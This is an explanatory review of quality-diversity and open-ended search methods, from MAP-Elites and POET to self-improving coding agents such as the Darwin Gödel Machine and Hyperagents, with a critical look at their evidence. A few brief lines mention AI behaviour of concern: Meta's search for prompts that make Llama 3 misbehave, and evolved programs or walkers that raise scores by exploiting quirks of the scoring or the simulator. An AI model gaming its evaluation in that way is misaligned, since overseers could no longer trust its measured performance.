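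The same paper tested whether goal switches happened mostly between similar cells. Each cell had five objectives. Any two cells shared 1.87 of them on average, while cells that exchanged a successful child shared about 1.9, a statistically significant but very small difference. In Mouret and Clune's neural networks, however, most parents were close to their children on the grid. The distance between a useful stepping stone and the solution it leads to seems to depend on the problem and on how the user defines the cells. This is a reason to store many kinds of solutions, even if most never contribute anything.

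### An archive of places to return to

An archive can also store situations. Go-Explore is a method for games and other tasks in which a program has to act for a long time before it receives any reward. Clune, who worked on it, describes it in a set of slides as "an enhanced version of MAP-Elites". The program picks a situation it has reached before, goes back to it and explores from there. It adds any new situations to the archive, along with a way of reaching them. If it finds a better way to reach a stored situation, it replaces the old way.

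Returning to a saved position before exploring helps in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that rarely gives points. A program that starts from the beginning each time has to repeat every difficult jump before it can try anything new, and the score gives it no incentive to do so. With an archive, the program can save a position that has earned no points and use it as a stepping stone, starting later attempts from there.

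Around 2019, Go-Explore scored far higher than earlier programs on two Atari games. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it averaged 660,000 points. Its best policy completed 1,141 levels and scored about 18 million, compared with a human record of 1,219,200. On *Pitfall*, it averaged 59,000 points, while no earlier program had scored above zero without either a human demonstration or a fully predictable test version of the game.

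While exploring, it relied on a predictable version of the game so that it could return to any stored position. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the best route and cope with random variation. Clune proposed a similar approach for robots, which could solve a hard task in a predictable simulation before learning to handle the real world. Outside a simulation, returning to an earlier situation may be as difficult as reaching it the first time.

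### The limits of the grid

MAP-Elites has since become part of larger AI systems. Mouret's online introduction, *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, mentions Google's AlphaEvolve, which has discovered new mathematical results, and Meta's use of the method to find prompts that make its Llama 3 language model misbehave. The basic algorithm still depends on features that somebody has chosen, which gives the user some power to steer it.

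The choice of features also determines which solutions compete. In Nordmoen and colleagues' experiment, a robot with four joints in a row and one with a joint in each of four legs could have had the same numbers of modules. The program would then have put them in the same cell and deleted the slower one, despite their differences. More features would put such robots in separate cells, but the number of cells grows very quickly. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. Clune reports that it took 40 million simulated trials to produce one archive of about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground.

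Researchers have tried to automate the choice of features. The Innovation Engine did this only in part, because people had supplied the 1,000 categories. Lehman and colleagues point out that it could explore a very wide range of images but that its criteria for what was interesting never changed. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) applies methods that find the main ways in which sounds differ, without categories or labels, and uses those differences as features. It measures the quality of a sound separately, for instance by its similarity to a reference sound. People no longer have to name the features, but they still decide how the program finds them and what counts as good.

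In a contest, how good a solution is also depends on the opponent. Many earlier searches avoided this problem by evolving one side against a fixed set of opponents, which could produce solutions that worked only against that set. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that evolves both sides in turn. It builds a varied archive for one side, then builds an archive for the other side against opponents selected from the first. As the sides alternate, the opponents can get harder to beat.

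A fixed grid can also fill up, after which the search can improve the solution in each cell but cannot add a new kind. Mouret and Clune concluded that MAP-Elites, by definition, cannot be open-ended. They contrasted it with nature, where beavers build dams that create places for other species to live.

A larger grid postpones the problem. Jónsson and colleagues added five possible durations to their 521 categories, making 2,605 cells, and found that the best violin design at one second was rarely the best at five. The average number of goal switches per category rose from 21.7 to 29.1, much less than the fivefold growth of the grid, which they take as a sign that the sounds had specialised.

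*Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (2023) instead let the meaning of the cells change. It stored pairs of landscapes and simulated creatures that could walk across them, and one version sorted the landscapes partly by how badly a neural network reconstructed them. The network does worst on landscapes unlike its training data, so the same landscape can move to a different cell as the network learns. The aim was to produce new problems endlessly, as POET tries to do, but with a grid. The work was preliminary, and its only task was walking.

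A bigger or more flexible grid does not bring back solutions the program has deleted. In the small example with four cells, the program deleted the robot with a speed of 5 as soon as it found a faster one. One mutation of the deleted robot might have produced a robot with a speed of 9 in the empty cell, but the program had no way to detect this. Mouret and Clune suggest storing more than one solution per cell, which would save some of these stepping stones but leave fewer trials for each solution. Jónsson and colleagues kept the complete history of their searches in Git, a system programmers use to save every version of their code. The researchers could look up any earlier champion, but the search bred only from the current ones.

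## What is gained when the system also invents the problems?

Some researchers have let the problems evolve along with the solutions so that the search doesn't run out of new challenges. As the solvers learn from new problems, harder problems become worth trying.

### Mazes that have to be solvable

Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved two populations, one of mazes and one of neural networks that navigate them. Individuals in each population had to meet a minimal criterion, which is a pass mark with no reward for exceeding it. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one of the current mazes, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. Without a behaviour descriptor or a novelty archive, a single run produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes, along with networks that could solve them.

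This rule does not reward mazes for being difficult. A random change that adds a wall survives if some network can already get past it, so complexity builds up only by drift. Wang and colleagues, who designed POET partly in response, point out that nothing pushes a network to get better at a maze it has already solved. They also note that the program deletes any maze that no current network can solve, even if one of them could have learned to solve it with a little training.

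### POET's loop

POET adds that training. In the 2019 experiments, its environments were obstacle courses seen from the side, and its agents were simulated two-legged walkers. A neural network reads 24 measurements, ten of them distances to the terrain, and drives the motors at the hips and knees. At each moment the walker earns

130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in body tilt) − 0.00035 × (motor torque)

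A walker that falls loses 100 points, and the attempt ends. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

A short list of numbers describes each course: the ranges of stump heights and gap widths, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. The run begins with one flat course and one untrained walker. The program then repeats three operations.

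POET creates new courses by mutating old ones whose walkers score at least 200. A mutation might make the stumps a little higher or the gaps a little wider. Each new course starts with a copy of its parent's walker, and the program discards the course if that walker scores below 50 (too hard for now) or above 300 (too easy). It ranks the rest by how much they differ from other courses, past or present, using the measure from novelty search, and admits the most novel first. One passage in the paper instead describes giving priority to the courses with the lowest scores. Before admitting a course, the program also tests the walkers from all the other courses on it, in case it is too easy for one of them.

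The lower limit is the main difference from minimal criterion coevolution. A score of 50 is far below 230, so the list can include courses that no walker can yet solve.

The program also trains every walker on its own course. It uses a method called evolution strategies, which tests many slightly altered copies of a network and shifts the network towards the alterations that scored well. In its basic form, one step is

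new θ = θ + α × (1/(nσ)) × [E(θ + σε₁)ε₁ + … + E(θ + σεₙ)εₙ]

Here θ is the list of the network's connection weights, each ε is a list of random numbers, σ sets the size of the alterations, E is the score and α sets the size of the step. The number of copies, n, was 512. Other training methods could replace this one.

The program periodically attempts transfers, which are goal switches among problems it has generated itself. It tests every walker on every other course, both as it is and after one training step there. If the best candidate outscores the course's current walker, a copy of the candidate replaces that walker.

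The list holds at most 20 courses. When it is full, the program removes the oldest course and its walker. It keeps the numbers that describe old courses, but only to avoid treating similar ones as new. A skill therefore survives only if a walker on another course has acquired it, through a transfer or by descent.

### What the walkers could do

Wang and colleagues first tested whether the same training method could solve POET's courses without POET. They trained new walkers from scratch on three courses, one with wide gaps, one with very rough ground and one with high stumps. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, respectively. POET's walkers had exceeded the pass mark of 230 on all three. Two further courses, one with very large steps and one with a mixture of obstacles, gave similar results.

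The failed walkers had typically learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle. One lowered a foot to the bottom of the first gap and balanced there until time ran out. The reward is deceptive because trying to cross usually ends in a fall, which carries a 100-point penalty, while standing still carries none.

The researchers then gave new walkers a curriculum, a series of courses that led from flat ground to the target. At each stage, every obstacle setting either stayed the same or moved one step closer to its target value, and the walker advanced when it scored 200. The researchers graded the targets with thresholds of 1.2 times the stump height, 2 times the gap width and 4.5 times the roughness in the standard version of the walking task. A course that met one threshold was "challenging", one that met two was "very challenging" and one that met all three was "extremely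 challenging".

The POET paper tested a training curriculum five times on each of 18 target courses taken from three POET runs. Agents trained on it often solved the courses graded "challenging" but failed on the two harder grades.

In each run, the program tested outside candidates on a course about 19,000 times, and a candidate replaced the resident in 49% to 54% of cases. To find out whether these transfers mattered, the researchers ran POET three more times with transfers switched off. Those runs covered less of the range of possible courses and neither created nor solved any extremely challenging ones.

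### A skill that came back

One transfer shows how a harder problem can help with an easier one. On the original flat course, a walker had learned to move forward more or less on its knees, which worked well enough there. At iteration 400, the system created a child of the flat course with small stumps and started it with a copy of the kneeling walker. The copy could move forward, but it often stumbled.

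Over several hundred more iterations of training on the stumps, the copy learned to stand up and jump over them. At iteration 1,175, the program tested it on the flat course, where it outscored and replaced the kneeling walker. Further training there turned its upright gait into a faster one that used less energy. After 3,000 iterations its score was 349.

Wang and colleagues also trained the kneeling walker on flat ground for 3,000 iterations without transfers. Its gait barely changed, and it scored 309. Both scores are well above the pass mark, so the gain was in how well the walker moved. A typical curriculum would have missed this gain because it transfers a skill only once, from an easier course to a harder one, and never tries the result back on the easier one.

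### How far to trust the comparison

The targets in these tests were all courses that POET had already solved. Almost any search would look good if researchers judged it only on what it had achieved. Wang and colleagues explain that an open-ended search has no target fixed in advance, so researchers have to do some of the analysis afterwards. They also accept that POET cannot guarantee reaching a particular target. Their results show that POET solved courses that the other methods could not easily solve, but not how often it would solve a course chosen beforehand.

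They also had only one POET score per course to compare with several control scores. In their statistical test, they assumed that this score was typical of what POET would achieve, but a single success cannot establish that.

The curriculum was a fairly weak baseline. Its obstacles only got harder, in a random order that ignored what the walker found difficult, and a more adaptive curriculum might have done better. This one was chosen because similar step-by-step curricula were common in earlier research, and it did succeed on the easier targets.

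The computation was equal only in a limited sense. The curriculum received as many training steps as POET had used along the line of ancestors that led to the target, including lines that ran through transfers. This count excludes the other courses POET was training at the same time, which it needed as sources of transferred skills. Each full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Using POET to solve one particular course would require all of that computation, though the same run would also produce many different walkers.

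The runs without transfer are better evidence, because both versions invented their own courses and neither had to match the other's successes. However, switching off transfers also removed the trial training steps that go with them, so those runs used less computation. The reported p-value for the difference in coverage is below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but the test used cannot give a value below 0.05 when it compares three runs with three. The reported value must come from treating thousands of sampled courses as separate observations. The absence of extremely challenging courses in the runs without transfer is more persuasive than the p-value, though it too rests on three runs.

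### Drawing and comparing new landscapes

POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, up to fixed limits, so it would eventually run out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of obstacle settings with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The program evolves these networks with NEAT, the method from the novelty search experiments, so the early ground is flat or sloping and later ground can be more intricate.

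This made novelty harder to measure, because two drawing networks with very different connections can produce much the same hill. The program therefore compares landscapes by how the walkers rank on them, instead of comparing the networks' descriptions. It tests all current and archived walkers on each landscape, treats all very low scores as equal and all very high scores as equal, and converts the results into ranks between −0.5 and 0.5.

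Suppose three walkers rank 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on flat ground. The third walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy. On slightly bumpy ground the order is the same, so the distance between the two landscapes is zero, however different they look. On ground with high stumps, the raised leg becomes an advantage and the order reverses to −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The distance from flat ground is now √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41, so the stumps count as a new kind of problem.

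This measure uses no information specific to walking or terrain, so it could work for other kinds of task. On the original obstacle courses, the program needed 82% more computation to produce the same variety with this measure as with the hand-designed one. The measure also gives the archive another use, because a walker whose course has left the list still helps to distinguish new landscapes.

The researchers also made transfers stricter. A walker's score varies between attempts, so in the original system a newcomer could replace a better resident by luck. In the new version, the newcomer must beat the highest of the resident's five most recent scores, both before and after a training step. Replacements fell from 50.4% to 22.3% of attempts, and the program solved courses of the same variety and difficulty with about 80% of the computation the original needed. Wang and colleagues interpret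 the old rate as including many false positives. The 2019 success rate of about one in two therefore overstates how often a walker had learned something useful elsewhere.

They also repeated the earlier comparisons with a stronger design. From each of five runs they took three landscapes, one solved early, one midway and one late, each with the lowest initial score from that part of the run. They tried to solve these directly and with a curriculum that raised the ground from flat to its full height in steps of 2%. They tested each approach with the original training method and with proximal policy optimization, a standard method in reinforcement learning, making 300 attempts in total. Both approaches could solve early landscapes but not the late ones. The budget now included the tests of transfers into the ancestral courses, though the targets were still landscapes that POET had solved.

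Even the enhanced system produced specialists rather than a walker that could cope with every landscape. When the researchers tested the walkers from the first 80 landscapes of one run on all 80, most did well only on landscapes similar to their own. Walkers from later landscapes often failed on earlier ones. The enhanced system did, however, keep producing new landscapes for longer than the original.

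### Problems written as code

In both versions of POET, the task was always to cross the ground, and the designers wrote the reward function, so *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes POET's reward as one that "remains externally specified". If a program also invents the task, it can choose from far more problems, but most of them are pointless. For example, an agent could go on forever learning to kick a ball into a goal from slightly different positions, and every version would be new and learnable.

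*OMNI* (2023) proposed using a language model to decide which tasks are interesting, since these models learn from large amounts of text that shows what people find worthwhile. Selecting tasks this way worked better than choosing them at random or only by how fast the agent was learning. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had language models also write the tasks.

Their program keeps an archive of tasks that an agent has either learned or failed. It picks a task at random, retrieves the most similar ones, and gives them to a language model as context for proposing a new task in words. The model then writes the task as code for a physics simulator, including the objects, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. The program compares the new task with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if the model classifies it as uninteresting.

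If the task passes, an agent trains on it, starting from the skills learned on the most similar solved task. The model also writes the code that checks whether the agent has succeeded. After a failure, the model revises the task and the agent tries again, up to a limit. Tasks that remain unsolved go into the archive marked as failures.

In one run, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The program then generated a bridge with both, and an agent already trained on the moving segments learned to cross it. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks with platforms left out the pushing. In total, agents learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the program discarded one as uninteresting.

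A longer run of 200 iterations produced much more variety, with tasks ranging from kicking balls past moving obstacles to fetching objects from connected rooms. No agent trained in that run because training on every task would have taken too long, so the researchers assumed that all the tasks were solvable. The run shows the range of problems the model can propose, but it provides little evidence of what an agent could learn from them.

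Faldor and colleagues tested the archive by removing it, so that the model no longer saw earlier tasks. The proposed tasks became significantly less varied, as they did when the researchers removed the judgements of interest. They ran each version only three times, again assuming success. In the runs with real training, the success check was a weak point. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with its verdicts 72.7% of the time. A task wrongly marked as solved would enter the archive as a stepping stone that no agent has reached.

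### Inventing problems for a fixed goal

In other research, a program designs training problems for a single agent. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) groups this work with POET and OMNI-EPIC. Researchers can fix the goal beforehand, so they can also use this approach to test invented problems without choosing the targets afterwards.

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) trained an agent to play Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and combat in which later achievements depend on earlier ones. A language model wrote new levels, in which it could change the terrain, starting equipment, combat rules and goal. The agent spent 20% of its training on the ordinary game and the rest on generated levels.

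An archive stores the levels and records which ones descend from which. To choose a parent, the program looks for levels that the agent solves at least half the time and that have no offspring it can yet solve in even a quarter of attempts. Among these it favours levels with high learnability, defined as

p × (1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate. This is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and falls to zero when it always fails or always succeeds. The language model receives the chosen level and the agent's record, and writes a variant. One level, for instance, gave the agent extra resources and ready-made workstations for crafting iron armour. Once the agent could manage this, the model wrote a version without the help.

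After two billion steps of play, the agent averaged 48.55 points on ordinary Craftax worlds it had not seen. The best comparison method, training on the ordinary game, averaged 41.59. Earlier methods of selecting levels did no better than that, perhaps because they could vary only the layout of the world. The agent made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15% for the best alternative. It defeated one late-game enemy in 15% of games and another in 11%, while the other methods never defeated either. The budget counted steps of play but not the language model's computation.

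The researchers also tested what the archive contributed. When the program picked parent levels at random, the average fell only to 46.44, but success against the two late enemies fell to 0.6% and 0.1%, so choosing the right stepping stone mattered most for the hardest achievements. When the model received neither a parent level nor any information about the agent, the average fell to 41.12, about the same as with no invented levels. This version removed both at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

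Learnability can also mislead. If a level depends on a coin toss, the agent will keep winning half the time without learning anything, yet the level will still have the highest possible score. Mitsides and colleagues suggest also measuring whether the success rate is changing. They still consider it an open problem to tell useful stepping stones from distracting ones.

*SimWorld Studio* (2026) tested a similar idea in realistic 3D cities. A coding language model built the scenes, and a second language model learned to navigate them by writing rules based on its failures. Whenever the navigator did well enough, the system raised the difficulty by one of eight levels, which set the length of the route and the density of obstacles. On a separate navigation test, the navigator succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 72% after training at a fixed difficulty and 50% with no training. The fixed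 difficulty was the fourth-easiest level, so some of the gain may come simply from practice on harder routes.

Another experiment from the same project tested the effect of variety alone. The researchers kept training at 200 attempts and raised the number of different environments from one to 30, which improved success by 5.5 percentage points for the largest model they tested. The program that built the scenes also kept its own archive of reusable procedures, which it wrote to fix recurring faults. One of them clears surplus containers from a blocked maze. These procedures raised the measured quality of the scenes by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

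### Keeping old skills and making new worlds

When problems keep changing, an agent may lose the ability to solve old ones. POET avoids this by giving each course its own walker, but it eventually removes both. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, 2026) has language models write both the environments and the agents' strategies as code, and treats them as opponents in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. It then calculates a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, which sets the probability of choosing each strategy so that the worst-case result against any mix of environments is as good as possible. An old strategy can stay in use if it still protects against an old environment. In driving, maze and navigation tasks, the environments became steadily more complex.

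All these generators write code for an existing simulator or game engine, which keeps the physics and rules consistent but limits what they can invent. Mitsides and colleagues note that their system can rearrange the world of Craftax but cannot create entirely new mechanics. Faldor and colleagues suggest eventually letting the model modify simulators or write new ones, which in principle would allow any environment that a computer can simulate.

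Environments can also come from a world model, which has learned to predict what happens next from the current situation and the agent's action, so nobody has to write the rules. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) studies text-based world models for agents that use software tools. It warns that the usual kind of language model, which writes from left to right, is hard to steer reliably in this role and prone to hallucination, because the parts of a situation depend on one another in both directions. An agent trained in such a world could learn a skill that works only because the prediction was wrong. POET's walkers could also exploit quirks of their simulator, but the simulator applied the same rules to every walker, which made transfer tests a fair comparison.

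## What changes when language models write the next version?

Instead of altering a stored program at random, a search over computer programs can show the program and its score to a language model, which writes a changed version. The baker with no theory of bread changed one amount at random and baked again, but the model is more like a baker who has read thousands of cookbooks and who, seeing a flat loaf, suspects the yeast and changes that.

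A random change to computer code usually breaks it. A language model can read an error message and fix the fault, or add a technique from its training data that no stored program contains. But using a model makes it harder to tell where an improvement came from. When mutations are small and random, a complicated solution has to build up over many steps, so its ancestors must have mattered, whereas a language model might have written the same solution on its first attempt. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a higher score can come from a new algorithm, better settings for an old one, ideas the model learned in training, or a program that exploits quirks of the scoring.

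### Archives of programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for programs that score well on a given problem. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scoring function that the system cannot modify. AlphaEvolve takes programs from a database, puts them into a prompt and has a language model propose edits. It runs and scores each edited program before adding it to the database.

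AlphaEvolve's database supplies good earlier programs for reuse. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a successor, explains that such a database ranks programs by measures like score or diversity and deletes some when it is full. To keep the programs varied, AlphaEvolve can use MAP-Elites or islands, which are separate populations that evolve side by side. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists program length and code complexity among the features AlphaEvolve can use to balance variety against performance.

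The kissing problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits AlphaEvolve with improving a known lower bound on that number. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports that the system found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions. Other researchers have since used an open-source version of the design to look for grids of zeros and ones that hold as many ones as possible without containing a forbidden pattern (*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, 2026).

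These results do not show how much the database contributed. A strong model with the same scoring function might have done as well without the database.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had coding agents improve their own code. A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it read, write and run programs. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the surrounding software the scaffold, which includes the prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) changes only the scaffold, not the language model. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the DGM tests each change instead.

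A run begins with one agent in the archive. This agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole. In each of 80 iterations, the program picks a parent from the archive. A separate language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer. The parent then makes this improvement in a copy of its own code.

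The program tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on 50 more if the child can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects, it tests the strongest agents on another 140 tasks.

In the DGM, a child agent enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. It does not have to outperform its parent or differ from other agents. This is a minimal criterion, like the one Brant and Stanley used for mazes and the networks that solved them. Unlike MAP-Elites, the DGM never replaces an agent with a better one.

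The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score and on how many working children it already has. Each agent with a less than perfect score gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the fraction of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The program picks each agent with a probability proportional to its weight. The rule draws on Go-Explore, the method that returned to stored positions in Atari games.

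Suppose the archive holds three agents. One solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. Another solves 40% and has no children, so its weight is about 0.27. The third solves 20% and also has no children, so its weight is about 0.05. The program would pick the 40% agent about 65% of the time, the 50% agent 24% and the 20% agent 11%.

### What happened without the archive

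The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. These scores are low by the standards of late 2026, but the comparisons between versions are still informative:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
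|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent wrote every change, later agents could not use their better tools to build their successors. Progress came early and then slowed. In the version without an archive, each new agent replaced the last one as long as it could still edit code, and there was almost no progress.

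The version without an archive is a weak comparison because it also had no selection, so a working child replaced its parent even if it was much worse. The version that always built on the best agent is a better test of whether weaker agents are worth keeping as parents. It scored about ten points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and eight points lower on Polyglot. The Polyglot gap is four tasks out of 50, but the full system's score there was fairly stable, averaging 40.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

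A SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000. The full system may have cost more partly because it produced stronger agents, which take more tests and tend to cost more to run. Still, the cheaper versions might have narrowed the performance gap with another $12,000.

### A lineage with two setbacks

Two ancestors of the DGM's best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both. The DGM archived them because they could still edit code, and later built on them.

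The changes along this lineage were ordinary software engineering. One made the agent try again if its solution was empty or altered only the test files. Another let the agent's file tool show selected lines of a file, and a later agent extended that tool to replace an exact piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. A further change summarised older messages when a conversation grew too long for the model. Zhang and colleagues also mention agents that made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one.

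The archive preserved the lineage, but it is less certain that the two weak ancestors were stepping stones like the push that opens a finger trap, where the useful move has to look like a loss. A score from 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points, so a child can score below its parent without being worse. Even if the two agents were worse, their descendants may have succeeded despite the changes those two agents introduced.

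Most of these techniques were probably in the model's training data, since programmers use them routinely, but the system had to test them to determine which would help this particular agent. Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of the same finer editing tool led to very different scores. Because the archive kept earlier agents, the system could return to one and try another implementation.

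Some of the improvements also worked with other models. On SWE-bench, the scaffold evolved with an earlier Claude model raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, the scaffold evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, so much of what that search had accumulated may have been specific to o3-mini.

### Changing the procedure for making improvements

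The DGM cannot change the instructions for the model that diagnoses failures and proposes improvements. People wrote those instructions for coding tasks. The system also relies on better coders being better at modifying themselves, which would not help if the task were writing poetry.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the improvement procedure inside the program that it modifies. A hyperagent has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which writes the next version of both. The meta agent receives the code, the results of earlier agents and the number of iterations left. It can edit any part of the code, including its own instructions. As in the DGM, the algorithm favours parents that perform well and have few working children, and adds their offspring to an archive after testing. The rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

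Some hyperagents wrote tools to keep their own record of the search. One tool logged the score of every generation and calculated whether recent scores were improving. Another stored written notes. In one run, the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. According to the notes, generation 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, and generation 64 was more balanced. The notes included a recommendation to combine the two. A later version accepted 94% of papers, which the notes described as an overcorrection, and the meta agent tightened the criteria. A meta agent can therefore use lessons from several earlier agents, while a child in basic MAP-Elites inherits from only one parent.

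The researchers ran each version five times on paper decisions and on a second task, which was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The median scores on new test tasks were:

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| DGM, adapted to the tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
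| Each new agent replaces its predecessor | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The full system did significantly better than the version in which each new agent replaced its predecessor, but its advantage over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267, a gain similar to the original DGM's.

The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were not in the required format, so the zeros do not show that the model was unable to judge papers. The only possible answers were accept and reject, so an agent that learned the format could score well above zero by guessing. Much of the gap therefore depends on whether a line of agents learned the format and then avoided breaking itself. An archive helps because a broken agent does not have to be the next parent, but this benefit is different from finding an unlikely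 route to a good solution. As in the DGM experiment, the control removed selection along with the archive.

The researchers tested whether the improvement procedure itself had improved by moving evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent fixed and gave it 50 iterations to produce a good grader. With the original meta agent and task agent, the median gain was zero. Moving only the evolved task agent gave a gain of 0.100, and moving only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620. Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which is the procedure for making changes.

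The starting grader also made formatting errors, so part of this gain came from fixing them. In a longer test of 200 iterations, where the meta agent could keep changing, runs that started from evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The inherited procedure seems to have saved time more than it raised the final score.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

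Both systems favour parents with high scores because good agents are assumed to have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this assumption was often wrong. They compared the measure each system used to choose parents with the best score that an agent's descendants later achieved. For the DGM, the weighted correlation, which counted agents with more tests more heavily, was only 0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot.

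The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead values an agent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants:

value = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent A passes six of ten tests, and each of its two children passes three of ten. Its clade passes 12 of 30 tests, so A's value is 0.40. Agent B passes four of ten, but its two children pass six and seven. B's value is 17 out of 30, or about 0.57, so the program is more likely to build on B even though A has the higher score. An agent without descendants gets its value from its own tests alone.

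For each agent, the program draws a random number from a range of plausible values, then builds on the agent with the highest draw. The range is wider for a clade with few tests, so a new line can be chosen even when another agent has a higher value. This method, called Thompson sampling, becomes less exploratory as the budget runs out.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing from reproduction. The DGM tests every new agent on a batch of tasks, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine tests agents one task at a time and can abandon an agent that starts badly. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents in the archive. After 100 tests, the archive can grow only if it holds fewer than 16 agents.

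The clade measure predicted the success of later descendants much better, with correlations of 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. The researchers excluded test results that would have revealed that success. The measure resembles the curiosity score in Nordmoen and colleagues' robot experiments, which favoured parents whose children had entered the archive, but the clade measure counts every later generation.

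The improvement in the final agents was smaller. Both systems started at 40% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. With 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the DGM reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The saving in computation was clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the DGM used 1,231, though some of this saving came from running more steps in parallel.

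### Comparisons at equal cost

The same experiment included the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always builds on its best agent so far. SICA scored 50.0% on SWE-bench, only two tasks behind the DGM, even though it got stuck in repeated errors after 360 of its 800 tests. On Polyglot, SICA scored 25.4% and the DGM scored 27.1%. In a test by the DGM's own builders, always building on the best agent had lowered the DGM's SWE-bench score by about ten points. The advantage of building on weaker agents was therefore much smaller when another group used different models and gave each system the same number of tests.

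None of these comparisons includes plain repeated sampling, in which a model writes many independent programs and the best one is kept. Gideoni and colleagues tested this method on nine mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve had also been run. They compared it with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that chooses parents from its stored programs, and gave each method $20 in model fees. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems.

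They also tried generating a batch of programs, showing the model a few random ones that ran, and asking for another batch. This matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because of the expense, so the individual wins are not very reliable. But on ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

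The batch method still uses earlier programs as stepping stones, but it takes them only from the previous batch and does not select the best ones. It matched or beat AIDE, a specialised system, in six of ten machine-learning competitions, while repeated sampling did so in only two. Together, these results suggest that reusing earlier programs can help, but elaborate rules for storing and choosing them often add little.

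AlphaEvolve did much better than the simple methods on the kissing problem in 11 dimensions. It found 593 spheres, while both simple methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402. Gideoni and colleagues expected iterative methods to do better on this problem, because language models tend to construct an answer directly instead of extending a known one. But AlphaEvolve probably also had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so its lead is not good evidence that its database helped.

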